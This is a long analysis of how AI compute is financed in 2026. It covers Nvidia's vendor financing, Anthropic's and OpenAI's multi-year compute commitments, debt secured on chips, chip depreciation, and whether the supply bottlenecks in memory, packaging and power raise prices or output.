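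Investors disliked the original plan. Nvidia's shares fell about 5% on 27 July 2026, after the first reports of it. The price of credit default swaps on Nvidia's bonds, a form of insurance against default, had its largest one-day rise since active trading began the previous November, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal*. The same reports mentioned a possible $350 billion deal to finance OpenAI's chips, so the guarantee may not have caused the whole reaction. The swaps had also been very cheap, so a record rise doesn't mean that investors expected Nvidia to default. The companies reworked the guarantee so that Nvidia would take less risk, and people familiar with the talks told the Journal that they did so because of investors' concerns.

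Nvidia also looked for others to provide more of the financing. On 10 August it announced preliminary agreements with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion for companies that want to buy its systems. Vivek Arya of Bank of America saw this as a move away from vendor financing, while traders at Wells Fargo thought Nvidia would remain involved in the financing. The Ohio guarantee, signed a week later, supports the traders' view.

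When Huang left Nvidia in November 2026, Colette Kress, the finance chief, also became interim chief executive. She promised stricter conditions, which Observer's *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026) interpreted as the end of unconditional support. But investors in neoclouds were evidently encouraged. Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN rose by 9% or more that night, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*. Nvidia's agreements with neoclouds had fallen from $36 billion to $32 billion during the quarter, but its guarantees had risen from $108.5 billion to $118 billion. Nvidia had not yet paid out on any of the guarantees, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026).

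### Lucent and Nortel

Critics most often compare Nvidia with the companies that sold equipment to telephone and internet networks around 2000. Lucent had committed $8.1 billion to finance its customers, equal to 24% of its yearly revenue. Nortel had extended $3.1 billion and Cisco had promised $2.4 billion. Many of the borrowers were new telephone companies that spent more cash than they earned. Investors stopped funding them in early 2001, and 47 of them went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003.

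Suppliers failed to collect between a third and four fifths of their loans. Lucent set aside $3.5 billion for bad debts in 2001 and 2002, but it lost more from orders that disappeared. Its annual revenue fell from $37.9 billion in 1999 to $11.8 billion in 2002. A supplier that worries only about what its customers owe may therefore overlook the larger risk of losing their orders.

In 2025 Tunguz put Nvidia's vendor financing at 67% of its annual revenue, but $100 billion of the $110 billion total was a planned investment in OpenAI that mostly never happened. Later figures allow a better comparison. Nvidia's revenue was about $294 billion in the first nine months of its financial year, and it forecast $130 billion for the final quarter, for a full-year total of about $424 billion.

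| | Lucent, 2000 | Nvidia, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Support for customers | $8.1bn of loan commitments | $65.5bn of private shareholdings, $32bn of neocloud agreements, up to $118bn of guarantees |
| Share of a year's revenue | 24% | about 51% |
| Yearly cash from operations | about $0.3bn | about $200bn |
| Capacity | large surplus of fibre | shortage of AI chips |

The 51% figure is rough because it includes unrealized gains and shares in some companies that buy few chips, leaves out Nvidia's shares in listed companies, and counts the guarantees at their maximum. Even so, Nvidia seems to support its customers on a larger scale than Lucent did, relative to its sales. Nvidia can afford this much more easily, since its total is about one year's operating cash flow, while Lucent had promised more than 25 times its annual operating cash flow.

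Nvidia's customers are also stronger on the whole. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion data centre revenue in the quarter to October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. But sales to everyone else, including most of the companies that need Nvidia's financial help, grew 195% in a year, compared with 71% for hyperscalers.

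The difference in idle capacity is harder to measure. Networks reportedly used less than 0.002% of their fibre's capacity in 2000, but that figure seems to include speeds the fibre could reach only with better equipment, so it exaggerates the surplus. There was certainly still too much fibre, whereas there are too few AI chips in 2026. But Lucent's customers also had plenty of orders from investors in 1999, and the AI shortage could end if labs lose their funding. Unused chips would become obsolete sooner than unused fibre, which new customers could still use years later.

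### The critics and the replies

Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, predicted that Nvidia's first OpenAI announcement would fuel "circular" concerns, and Goldberg called such deals typical of a bubble. One concern is that when a supplier has invested in both a lab and the cloud company that rents the supplier's chips to the lab, investors struggle to work out how much demand comes from people who use AI. Critics also worry that one failure could spread. If OpenAI stopped paying, Nvidia could lose a customer and an investment and have to pay what it owed under its guarantees, and the neoclouds that rely on Nvidia might then lose its support.

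Nvidia denies that the Ohio deal is circular and says that OpenAI will pay the lease. That is true if all goes well, but critics had asked whose credit made the lease possible, and it was Nvidia's. Nvidia's better argument is that many other companies could use the site if OpenAI left, because a great deal of software runs on Nvidia chips. This would protect Nvidia well if OpenAI failed because rivals took its customers, since those rivals would need compute. It would help much less if demand for AI in general had fallen.

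UBS replied to the critics in autumn 2025 with three arguments. The OpenAI deal would provide at most 13% of Nvidia's expected revenue for 2026, Nvidia would invest only as OpenAI made progress, and the big technology companies paid for most AI spending from their own cash. By late 2026 these arguments were weaker. Nvidia values OpenAI's existing and planned orders at roughly $600 billion through 2030. Spread evenly over four years, that is $150 billion a year, or 29% of Nvidia's annualized sales forecast for the quarter to January 2027 (a share that will fall if its other sales keep growing). Most hyperscalers now also spend more than their operations bring in. The Ohio guarantee still depends on progress, since it covers only finished buildings.

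The Financial Times takes a position between the two sides. It argues that vendor financing makes more sense for Nvidia than for a car maker, because labs could not otherwise raise money fast enough to build what they think they need. Because Nvidia both supplies and finances the labs, their success or failure affects it twice. The newspaper considers guarantees more worrying than shares, since a guarantor may have to find new money in a crisis, while a shareholder can lose only what it has already paid. Nvidia takes in about $200 billion of cash a year, so it could survive the failure of one or two customers.

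That seems the most reasonable view of Nvidia itself. Jan Frederik Slijkerman of the bank ING goes further and sees no risk to the industry as a whole, according to DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026). His view is harder to accept, because Nvidia's strength protects those who hold its guarantees but does little for those who lent to labs and neoclouds without a guarantee.

### Which labs get help

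Chip makers mainly support independent labs that plan to spend more cash than they have. Hyperscalers seldom need the money, although Meta accepted a warrant from AMD.

| Lab | Support | What the lab gives |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30bn and the Ohio guarantee from Nvidia, warrant from AMD | shares, Nvidia's exclusive place at the Ohio site, orders for up to 6 GW of AMD chips |
| Anthropic | two investments of $10bn from Nvidia, $2.5bn from AMD | shares (non-voting in the November 2026 sale), first use of Nvidia's systems |
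| Meta | warrant from AMD | orders for up to 6 GW of AMD chips |
| Safe Superintelligence | investment from Nvidia, size undisclosed | shares, access to its research, work on Nvidia's future systems |

Small labs can get money from chip makers too. In July 2026 Nvidia announced an investment in Safe Superintelligence, a lab started by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The investment would let the lab increase its compute about tenfold. Nvidia had gained what it called rare access to the lab's closely guarded research. This access may be worth more to Nvidia than the lab's orders, because a chip maker that knows what researchers are trying can design its next chips to suit their work.

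This support probably increases competition between labs, because cheaper financing narrows the gap between independent labs and those inside large companies such as Google and Meta. As in the Tullock contest, a lab with cheaper compute has a better chance of winning. If Nvidia's guarantee takes one percentage point off the interest on $75 billion of debt for the Ohio site, it saves $750 million a year, some of which OpenAI may get through lower rent, while a lab without such a backer has to pay the full rate.

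Nvidia has an incentive to keep several labs and neoclouds in business because Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and Nvidia risks losing sales when they win customers. Daniel Newman, chief executive of the research firm Futurum Group, describes Nvidia's support for neoclouds as a bet on large data centre owners that won't look for alternatives to its chips.

Competition between chip makers may suffer. OpenAI has its own chip, Jalapeno, but has agreed to fill 4.25 gigawatts of capacity in Ohio with Nvidia's systems, with some undisclosed exceptions. That shuts AMD and other suppliers out of the same space. AMD's warrants encourage competition, because they pay OpenAI and Meta to buy from a second supplier. Anthropic has kept the most freedom, and runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. It could bargain from a stronger position than OpenAI because it had plenty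 of cash and several suppliers competing for its orders.

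## Long contracts and debt secured on chips

A lab that wants computing capacity in 2028 usually has to commit to paying for it years earlier, because someone must order the chips, put up the building and connect the power. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for compute, with payments running to 2045, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The total is about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

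Meta has made commitments of a similar size. At the end of September, it had $355.7 billion to pay on leases that had not yet begun and $454.5 billion under other contracts it can't cancel, as 정 (2026) reports in *천문학적 AI 투자⋯美 빅테크, 어디에 얼마나 쓰나*. But those sums equal only about three years of Meta's revenue.

### How a lab reserves capacity

Under a take-or-pay contract, a customer pays for an agreed minimum of capacity even if it uses less. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. If it spends less, it must pay the difference, as Mint explains. Anthropic can end the contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Anthropic's contract with Google has similar terms.

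In an equipment lease, the lab rents specific machines. Anthropic leases TPU systems through Broadcom for five years at a time, and neither side can cancel unless the other defaults. If a much better chip appears in the second year, Anthropic must still pay rent on the old ones through the fifth year.

Buildings and power connections outlast chips, so data centre leases run longer. The developer TeraWulf has a 20-year lease for about 401 megawatts at a site in Kentucky, with delivery due in 2027 and 2028, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic has begun to lease more of its sites and chips itself, under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct. It wants to depend less on cloud companies that also sell rival models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.

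Some rentals are easy to end. In May 2026 SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but that either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice (quoted in Willison, 2026). The payments would total about $45 billion. Elon Musk then described the deal as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice afterwards, according to Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO*. By that description, Anthropic had committed to about nine months' rent, or $11 billion. SpaceX, which owns a rival lab, can also take the chips back at the same short notice.

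### Anthropic's commitments by partner

Tom's Hardware listed the deals that Anthropic named in its October filing.

| Partner | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (TPU leases) | $161.2bn before interest | five years from delivery, which began in 2026 | only on default |
| Google and other TPU providers (reserved capacity) | $125–150bn | delivery 2028–2031 | not stated |
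| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5bn | into 2029 | on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | at least $114.5bn | to July 2033 | only for a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | at least $110bn | to April 2036 | only for a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9bn | to May 2033 | for a serious breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | up to $44.6bn | into 2033 | in limited cases, such as late delivery |
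| Lambda | about $41.3bn | into 2034 | $34.9bn of it, if Lambda can't secure a site in time |
| AMD | over $20bn | from 2027 | only for a serious breach by AMD |
| Total | $782–807bn | | |

The amounts in the table account for most of the gap between the published totals. In September, Reuters reported a total of $518 billion from a confidential draft of the prospectus, in a story CNA carried as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. That total covered six partners: Broadcom, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AMD and SpaceXAI. By late October, the amounts for Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI had grown by a combined $53 billion. Adding $86 billion for the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda, and $125 billion to $150 billion for reserved TPU capacity, gives a total of $782 billion to $807 billion. MarketWatch also arrived at $807 billion, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals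 AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns that this sum mixes firm commitments with possible spending.

Anthropic left its own total blank in October. It gave a figure of $895.4 billion on 2 November, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, and raised it to $900.9 billion eight days later. The total runs to 2045, but no deal in the table has a stated end later than 2036, so the total probably includes long data centre leases that the table leaves out. These other commitments come to at least $88 billion if the $895.4 billion includes the reserved TPU capacity, or about $238 billion if it doesn't.

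According to Reuters, Anthropic can't cancel, or must pay for regardless of use, about 80% of the $518 billion. The share is lower in later counts because they include more flexible deals. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's $671.5 billion in signed contracts, or about two thirds, as non-cancelable.

### What happens if revenue stalls

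Only $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year, so the payments alone would slightly exceed its annual revenue at that rate.

Anthropic spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue on compute and had an operating margin of −3%, so its other costs took 45% of revenue, or about $31 billion a year. Sales and marketing, which includes fees paid to companies that resell Claude, came to about 19% of revenue in the first half. Suppose that sales and marketing costs rise and fall with revenue, that the remaining $18 billion stays fixed, and that Anthropic's compute costs for the year equal the payments due.

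| Revenue over the year | Payments due | Other costs | Surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| doubles to $136bn | $71bn | $43bn | +$22bn |
| stays at $68bn | $71bn | $31bn | −$33bn |
| falls by a third to $45bn | $71bn | $26bn | −$52bn |

To break even, Anthropic would need revenue of about $109 billion, 60% above its third-quarter pace. Its revenue grew 47% in that quarter, so this is well within reach. The surplus in the top row is probably too large, because a lab whose sales double would have to rent more chips at short notice. The shortfalls may also be too large, because some of the other costs, such as pay in shares, use no cash.

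Anthropic could survive a bad year, but a long slump would be harder because its payments grow as suppliers deliver the capacity. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit lines, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, and it raised about $118 billion more in November. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals with stated amounts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once they are running. If revenue were stuck at $45 billion by then, Anthropic would lose about $84 billion a year and use up its $264 billion in just over three years. Cancelling the SpaceXAI rental would save about $37 billion a year and make the money last more than five years.

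Anthropic forecasts revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei's Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026). That would comfortably cover these payments.

### OpenAI's changing totals

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so its totals come from executives' remarks, leaks and suppliers' announcements.

| Date | Total | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
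| 2025 | $1.4tn | none given | commitment to develop 30 GW, according to Sam Altman, its chief executive |
| February 2026 | about $600bn | through 2030 | target for compute spending |
| July 2026 | $750bn | by 2030 | projected compute spending |
| July 2026 | $856bn | 2026–2030 | projected spending on compute and infrastructure |
| December 2026 | over $730bn | mostly five to eight years | signed contracts, many counted at their maximum |

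iTnews' *OpenAI expects compute spend of around US$600 billion through 2030* gives both of the first two figures. The drop from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion looks like a drastic cut, but the two figures probably measure different things. Divided by 30 gigawatts, $1.4 trillion comes to $47 billion per gigawatt, almost exactly what Bernstein thought in June that it cost to build one. So the larger figure looks like the full cost of construction, whoever pays for it, while the smaller one is what OpenAI itself expected to spend by 2030.

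Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, describes the later increase as an attempt to give OpenAI's models an edge while labs compete for compute. The $856 billion figure comes from a presentation that OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cautions that this figure may include infrastructure that the February target left out, so part of the 43% rise may come from a change in what is counted.

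In the same presentation, OpenAI projected revenue of $840 billion for 2026 to 2030 and non-compute spending of $262 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. Compute alone would cost more than the company's revenue, leaving $278 billion to raise from other sources. By early December, revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, almost 20% below OpenAI's internal plan, according to *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026). If revenue fell 20% short over the whole period and spending stayed the same, the gap would grow to $446 billion.

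Totals that stop in 2030 also leave out the most expensive year. Mark Moerdler of Bernstein estimated in November that OpenAI's disclosed contracts imply $614 billion of spending through 2030, with annual spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031, as 杨 (2026) reports in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. Oracle's contract alone, worth about $300 billion over roughly five years from 2027, averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's current revenue. Moerdler assumes that every project finishes on time, and late data centres would delay some payments. OpenAI may also be able to cancel some of these contracts, but AIStockWire found no disclosed cancellation terms for most of them.

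### Loans secured on chips

Whoever buys the chips that a lab promises to rent often borrows the money and offers the chips as collateral. The lender can then seize and sell them if the payments stop. CoreWeave, an early example, had borrowed $2.3 billion against its H100s by 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is turning GPUs into capital, but questions exist around sustainability*.

In October 2025 xAI was reportedly raising $20 billion, about $12 billion of it as debt, through a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists for a single transaction. The vehicle would buy Nvidia chips with the borrowed money and lease them to xAI, whose rent would repay the lenders. The lenders would have a claim on the chips and the rent without competing with the creditors of xAI's other businesses. xAI would get the chips without borrowing the $12 billion itself, though it would have to keep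 paying the rent.

Anthropic uses the same method on a larger scale. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a financing vehicle that is borrowing $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems, which Anthropic will lease for five years. The lenders pay out the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt never far exceeds the collateral.

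Broadcom, which supplies the systems, supports $30 billion of this debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and it then covers the supported lenders' losses, up to $29 billion. If the vehicle still owed the full $34.5 billion and the racks sold for $15 billion, the supported lenders would get that $15 billion and another $15 billion from Broadcom, while the lenders of the remaining $4.5 billion would get nothing. These unsupported lenders charge 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the supported debt. Broadcom's promise can't explain the whole difference, because the supported lenders are also first in line for repayment.

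A second vehicle, announced in October 2026, will raise $63 billion to buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment for Anthropic. About $43.5 billion is senior debt, which borrowers repay first, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). Broadcom's possible liability is about $43 billion, or 68% of the financing, compared with 84% for the earlier vehicle, so lenders are apparently willing to take more of the risk themselves. Their collateral is also weaker than that of CoreWeave's lenders, because fewer customers can use TPUs than Nvidia's GPUs, as Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA points out.

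Under a March 2026 deal, Anthropic can borrow up to $42 billion from Broadcom to cover lease payments, by issuing convertible notes at 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at a 15% discount. This makes an early default less likely, but borrowing becomes more expensive when Anthropic most needs the money.

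Epoch AI concludes that financing probably won't limit the growth of frontier compute in the near term. Lenders committed nearly $50 billion to chips and data centres for a building programme Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. However, much of that debt depended on support from Broadcom or Google, so the conclusion holds only as long as suppliers keep offering such support.

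### How long a chip keeps its value

A lender who takes chips as collateral needs to know what they will be worth in a few years. So does anyone reading the chip owner's accounts, because yearly depreciation depends on how long the owner expects to use the chips.

Suppose a company buys $34.5 billion of chips and earns $9 billion a year from renting them out, after power and other running costs.

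| | Three-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation per year | $11.5bn | $5.75bn |
| Reported profit per year | −$2.5bn | +$3.25bn |
| Value in the accounts after two years | $11.5bn | $23bn |
| Value in the accounts after three years | nothing | $17.25bn |

The company receives the same cash whichever lifespan it assumes for its chips. If it assumes six years and the chips become worthless after three, it will report total profits of $9.75 billion over those three years and then write off $17.25 billion, for an overall loss of $7.5 billion. If it assumes three years and the chips keep earning for six, it will report losses at first and large profits later. The assumption affects when the company reports profits and losses, but the overall result depends on how long the chips actually earn money.

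A short chip life also hurts lenders. If they had lent $27.6 billion against these chips, with repayment in equal parts over five years, the company would still owe $16.6 billion after two years. If the company failed then, chips worth $23 billion would cover the debt, but chips worth $11.5 billion would leave the lenders $5.1 billion short.

Chips may have a short useful life because each new generation does more work with the same electricity and space. Microsoft recently let a contract with Oracle for older Nvidia chips lapse, partly because they no longer met its technical needs, according to Denar.mk's *Microsoft му врти грб на Oracle*, a summary of Bloomberg reporting. But Oracle had said in September that it was renewing contracts for four-year-old GPUs at 20% above their original price, which it could not do if those chips had lost their value after three years.

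Oracle's renewals are the stronger evidence, because they show what customers will pay for old chips, while Microsoft's decision shows only that one customer wanted something newer. But the renewals don't prove that six years is right, because nobody has yet seen what happens to a large stock of ageing AI chips when new ones are plentiful. Oracle renewed those contracts during a severe shortage, when customers took whatever they could get, and it had little reason to publicise any old chips it rented out for less. Electricity is a small part of a data centre's costs, so in a glut owners would probably keep old chips running, but at much lower rents.

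A long lease makes the AI lab bear the risk that the chips become outdated. To repay the $34.5 billion financing vehicle over five years at about 6% interest, Anthropic would have to pay roughly $8.2 billion a year, even if the TPUs were out of date after three years. The chips' value matters to the lenders only if Anthropic stops paying.

### Scarce supply and fixed costs

Anthropic defends its contracts as a way to secure scarce supply. It told investors that the availability of compute would be the main limit on demand for advanced AI, and it paid higher prices when it had to rent at short notice in the third quarter. If a gigawatt costs $10 billion a year under a long contract and $15 billion at short notice, a lab should sign the contract when it thinks it is more than two-thirds likely to need the capacity. That threshold is lower if capacity might not be available at short notice at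 any price.

The same contracts make compute a fixed cost, while much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who can cut their use far faster than Anthropic can cut its payments. Usage-based sales made up 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and two customers accounted for about a fifth of revenue in the first half, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*.

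Slowing down would therefore be expensive, whether the reason was weak sales or safety. If Anthropic left a quarter of its contracted compute idle for a year, it would pay about $18 billion for compute it didn't use. It would lose much less by moving chips from research to serving customers, but only if demand still exceeded what it could serve.

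## Whether more money brings more chips or dearer chips

A lab that raises an extra $10 billion can order more chips, but the industry gets more only if factories make more. Otherwise the lab outbids another buyer.

Money could make the supply chain for compute more efficient by producing more chips, by lowering the cost of each unit of computation, or by sending chips to the buyers who can do the most with them. It can improve one of these while worsening another. Suppose a shortage raises the rent of a chip from $2 to $3 an hour, and owners respond by ordering 20% more chips. Chip production rises, but computation costs more, and a hospital that can pay only $2.50 loses its chips to a lab that will pay $3. That may or may not be a better use of the chips, depending on what the lab does with them.

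### Two labs bidding for a fixed supply

In the basic Tullock contest, labs can buy as many chips as they like at a fixed price. Suppose instead that factories can deliver only S chips this year. At a price of p, two equal labs competing for a prize worth V each want V / (4p) chips, or V / (2p) between them. The price rises until this equals the supply:

p = V / (2S)

With a $400 billion prize and 4 million chips, the price is $50,000 per chip, and each lab pays $100 billion for 2 million chips. If investors decide the prize is worth $800 billion and give the labs money to match, the price doubles to $100,000. Each lab then spends $200 billion, still gets 2 million chips and still has an even chance of winning. The chip sellers receive all of the extra $200 billion that the two labs spend between them.

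Supply usually grows somewhat when prices rise. Economists measure this with the elasticity of supply. At an elasticity of 1, a 1% higher price increases the number of chips supplied by about 1%. If the elasticity is e, doubling the prize multiplies the price by 2^(1/(1 + e)) and the number of chips by 2^(e/(1 + e)).

| Elasticity of supply | Price per chip | Total chips | Chips per lab |
|---|---|---|---|
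| 0 (fixed supply) | $100,000 | 4.0m | 2.0m |
| 1 | $70,700 | 5.7m | 2.8m |
| 3 | $59,500 | 6.7m | 3.4m |
| unlimited | $50,000 | 8.0m | 4.0m |

The labs together spend $400 billion in every row. Elasticity depends mostly on how long manufacturers have to respond. Within a quarter it is close to zero if the factories are already full, but over five years manufacturers can build new factories.

A lab might pay more than this formula predicts. The formula assumes that a lab ignores how its purchases affect its rival, but when supply is fixed, each chip one lab buys leaves one fewer for the other. A lab that took this into account would pay up to V / S per chip, or $100,000 for the original $400 billion prize, and the two labs' combined spending on chips would then equal the entire prize. The effect is weaker in practice because most AI chips go to other buyers, so a lab that buys one more is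 usually not taking it from its closest rival.

### The bottlenecks

AI chips are made on wafers, thin discs of silicon on which a factory prints many chips at once. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C.C. Wei, the company's chief executive, said that it now takes five to seven years to develop a new manufacturing process, build capacity for it and reach high volume. Adding a factory for an existing process takes less time. 卜 reports that in October TSMC announced one more plant in Tainan for its 3-nanometre chips and expected volume production in the first half of 2028. TSMC can also convert older production lines, and is already moving some 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre work.

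Advanced packaging mounts a processor and its memory side by side on one base, so that data can move quickly between them. Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was tight enough to limit its customers' growth. He welcomed a competing method, Intel's EMIB, because it would meet some of the demand. In October TSMC still could not meet all the demand, although it was expanding packaging substantially every year. Packaging lines are usually quicker to build than wafer factories, so this shortage should be easier to relieve.

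High-bandwidth memory may stay scarce for longer. SK hynix makes almost half of the world's supply, and demand is twice what it can deliver, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026), a summary of Reuters reporting. SK hynix (2026) expects the memory shortage to last through 2030, partly because new factories take a long time to build. SK hynix has a reason to predict a long shortage while it negotiates long contracts, but its customers seem to agree. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) reports that 14 large customers had signed long-term agreements, up from 10 a quarter earlier. These agreements cover more than half of SK hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028.

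A finished chip also needs a site with electricity. TSMC's managers argued in January 2026 that wafers were a tighter limit than power, because the main cloud companies had planned their power supplies five or six years earlier, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Neoclouds and labs that started later have had less time to prepare. Only a few manufacturers build large transformers and gas turbines, and in 2025 buyers often waited two years or more for them. A grid connection can take even longer if the utility has to build new lines. In China, too, builders can't speed up grid construction to match the growth in computing power, according to SMM's September 2026 market review, *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*.

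Late data centres can stop a company from spending money it has. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, instead of the $50 billion it had forecast, because outside providers delivered late. It expected part of the missing capacity in the first half of 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026).

The scarcest input limits the output of the whole industry. If there is enough memory for 5 million chips, enough packaging for 6 million and enough power for 7 million, the industry can run only 5 million. Spending another billion dollars on data centres would not raise that number. Spending it on memory factories would, but only until packaging became the limit at 6 million. Meanwhile, buyers bid against each other for memory, so its makers can raise prices the most.

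### Evidence that chips are getting dearer

SK hynix's operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, rose from 47% in the third quarter of 2025 to 80% a year later, according to Infobae's *SK Hynix logra ventas récord y triplica el beneficio* (2026). Over the same year, revenue rose more than fourfold to 104.6 trillion won, while running costs rose about 63%, from roughly 13 trillion won to 21 trillion. If the company's memory output grew roughly in line with its costs, its average prices rose about 2.6-fold.

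Hardwareluxx's *Speicherboom* (2026) reports that between the second and third quarters, SK hynix's prices rose by a percentage in the high 20s for DRAM, which includes high-bandwidth memory, and in the mid-20s for storage chips. Its revenue rose 32%, so higher prices explain most of the revenue increase.

TSMC has not raised its prices as much as it could. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 59.5% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, and 66.4% a year later, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Wei joked in July that he was jealous of the memory makers' margins, but said that his customers could not survive a sudden fourfold or fivefold price rise. A supplier that charges less than buyers would pay has to ration its output,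 and the buyers who get it can keep the difference. TSMC's buyers are mostly chip designers such as Nvidia, which may or may not pass the saving on.

Nvidia's gross margin rose only from 73.4% to 74.8% in the year to October 2026, while its quarterly revenue doubled. Prices can still rise when the margin is steady. A company with a 75% margin charges $4 for every $1 of cost, so if memory for a chip costs $1,000 more, the company must add $4,000 to the price to keep the same margin. Nvidia is instead absorbing the higher costs on orders it has already accepted, and expects its margin to fall to 71% to 72% in the quarter to January 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion* (2026). It then plans to raise prices, so some of the increase in memory costs has yet to reach its customers.

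Part of the growth in hyperscalers' spending pays for the same equipment at higher prices. In April, Meta (2026) raised its capital expenditure forecast for the year by $10 billion, to between $125 billion and $145 billion, mainly because it expected components to cost more. Mark Zuckerberg singled out memory, according to MarketBeat's *Meta Platforms Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026). The increase was 8% of the earlier forecast, and most of it will not buy more compute.

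Rents for older chips are a better test than prices for new ones, because an H100 does the same calculations in October as in January. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, which uses figures from Ornn Data, reports that rents rose 35% for the H100 and 160% for the newer H200 between those months. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) uses the same provider's data but gives 54% and 143%, so the exact figures are doubtful. 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026) cites a separate index from Silicon Data, in which the H100 rose from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 by August. All three sources show that the same computation became much more expensive for customers who rent at short notice. Customers with older fixed-price contracts avoid the increase until those contracts end. Rents can also fall quickly. In the first quarter of 2026, rents for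 the H100 and B200 dropped to about 23% below their January level before they recovered.

In China, a customer can offer more than the market rent and still be unable to get chips. SMM's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* describes a buyer who offered up to 100,000 yuan a month for each H100 server in early September, 15% above the highest rent in SMM's index, and found none available. American export controls make chips unusually scarce in China, so its market is close to the fixed-supply case.

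### Evidence that supply is growing

TSMC raised its 2026 capital expenditure budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. It is trying to build and equip about 20 factories at once, instead of its usual four or five, according to SMM's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. Goldman Sachs forecasts that TSMC will spend $85 billion in 2027, and UBS forecasts $90 billion. TSMC expects its annual capacity for 2-nanometre chips, its most advanced, to more than double in 2027.

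SK hynix is expanding too. It expects to ship about 25% more DRAM in the fourth quarter of 2026 than in the third, and to have its new M15X plant fully running by the end of the year. It plans to invest much more in 2027 than in 2026. But not all the money buyers pay in a shortage goes into factories. SK hynix also plans to return about 100 trillion won ($75 billion) to its shareholders for 2026, more than its record third-quarter operating profit. Some of this comes from selling its stake in the Japanese memory maker Kioxia. The company may not be able to spend much more on factories quickly, but its shareholders are among the main beneficiaries of the race.

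Chip buyers can also pay for expansion directly. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $390 billion in October. Firm orders make it less risky for suppliers to build factories, and Nvidia says it may pay some suppliers in advance. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) reports agreements worth nearly $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor, and a plan to raise Nvidia's share of capacity at Kinsus, which makes the base layers for chip packages, more than 3.5-fold. These deals should add output. But the latest increase in total commitments came mainly from long-term memory contracts, and may reflect more memory, higher prices, or both.

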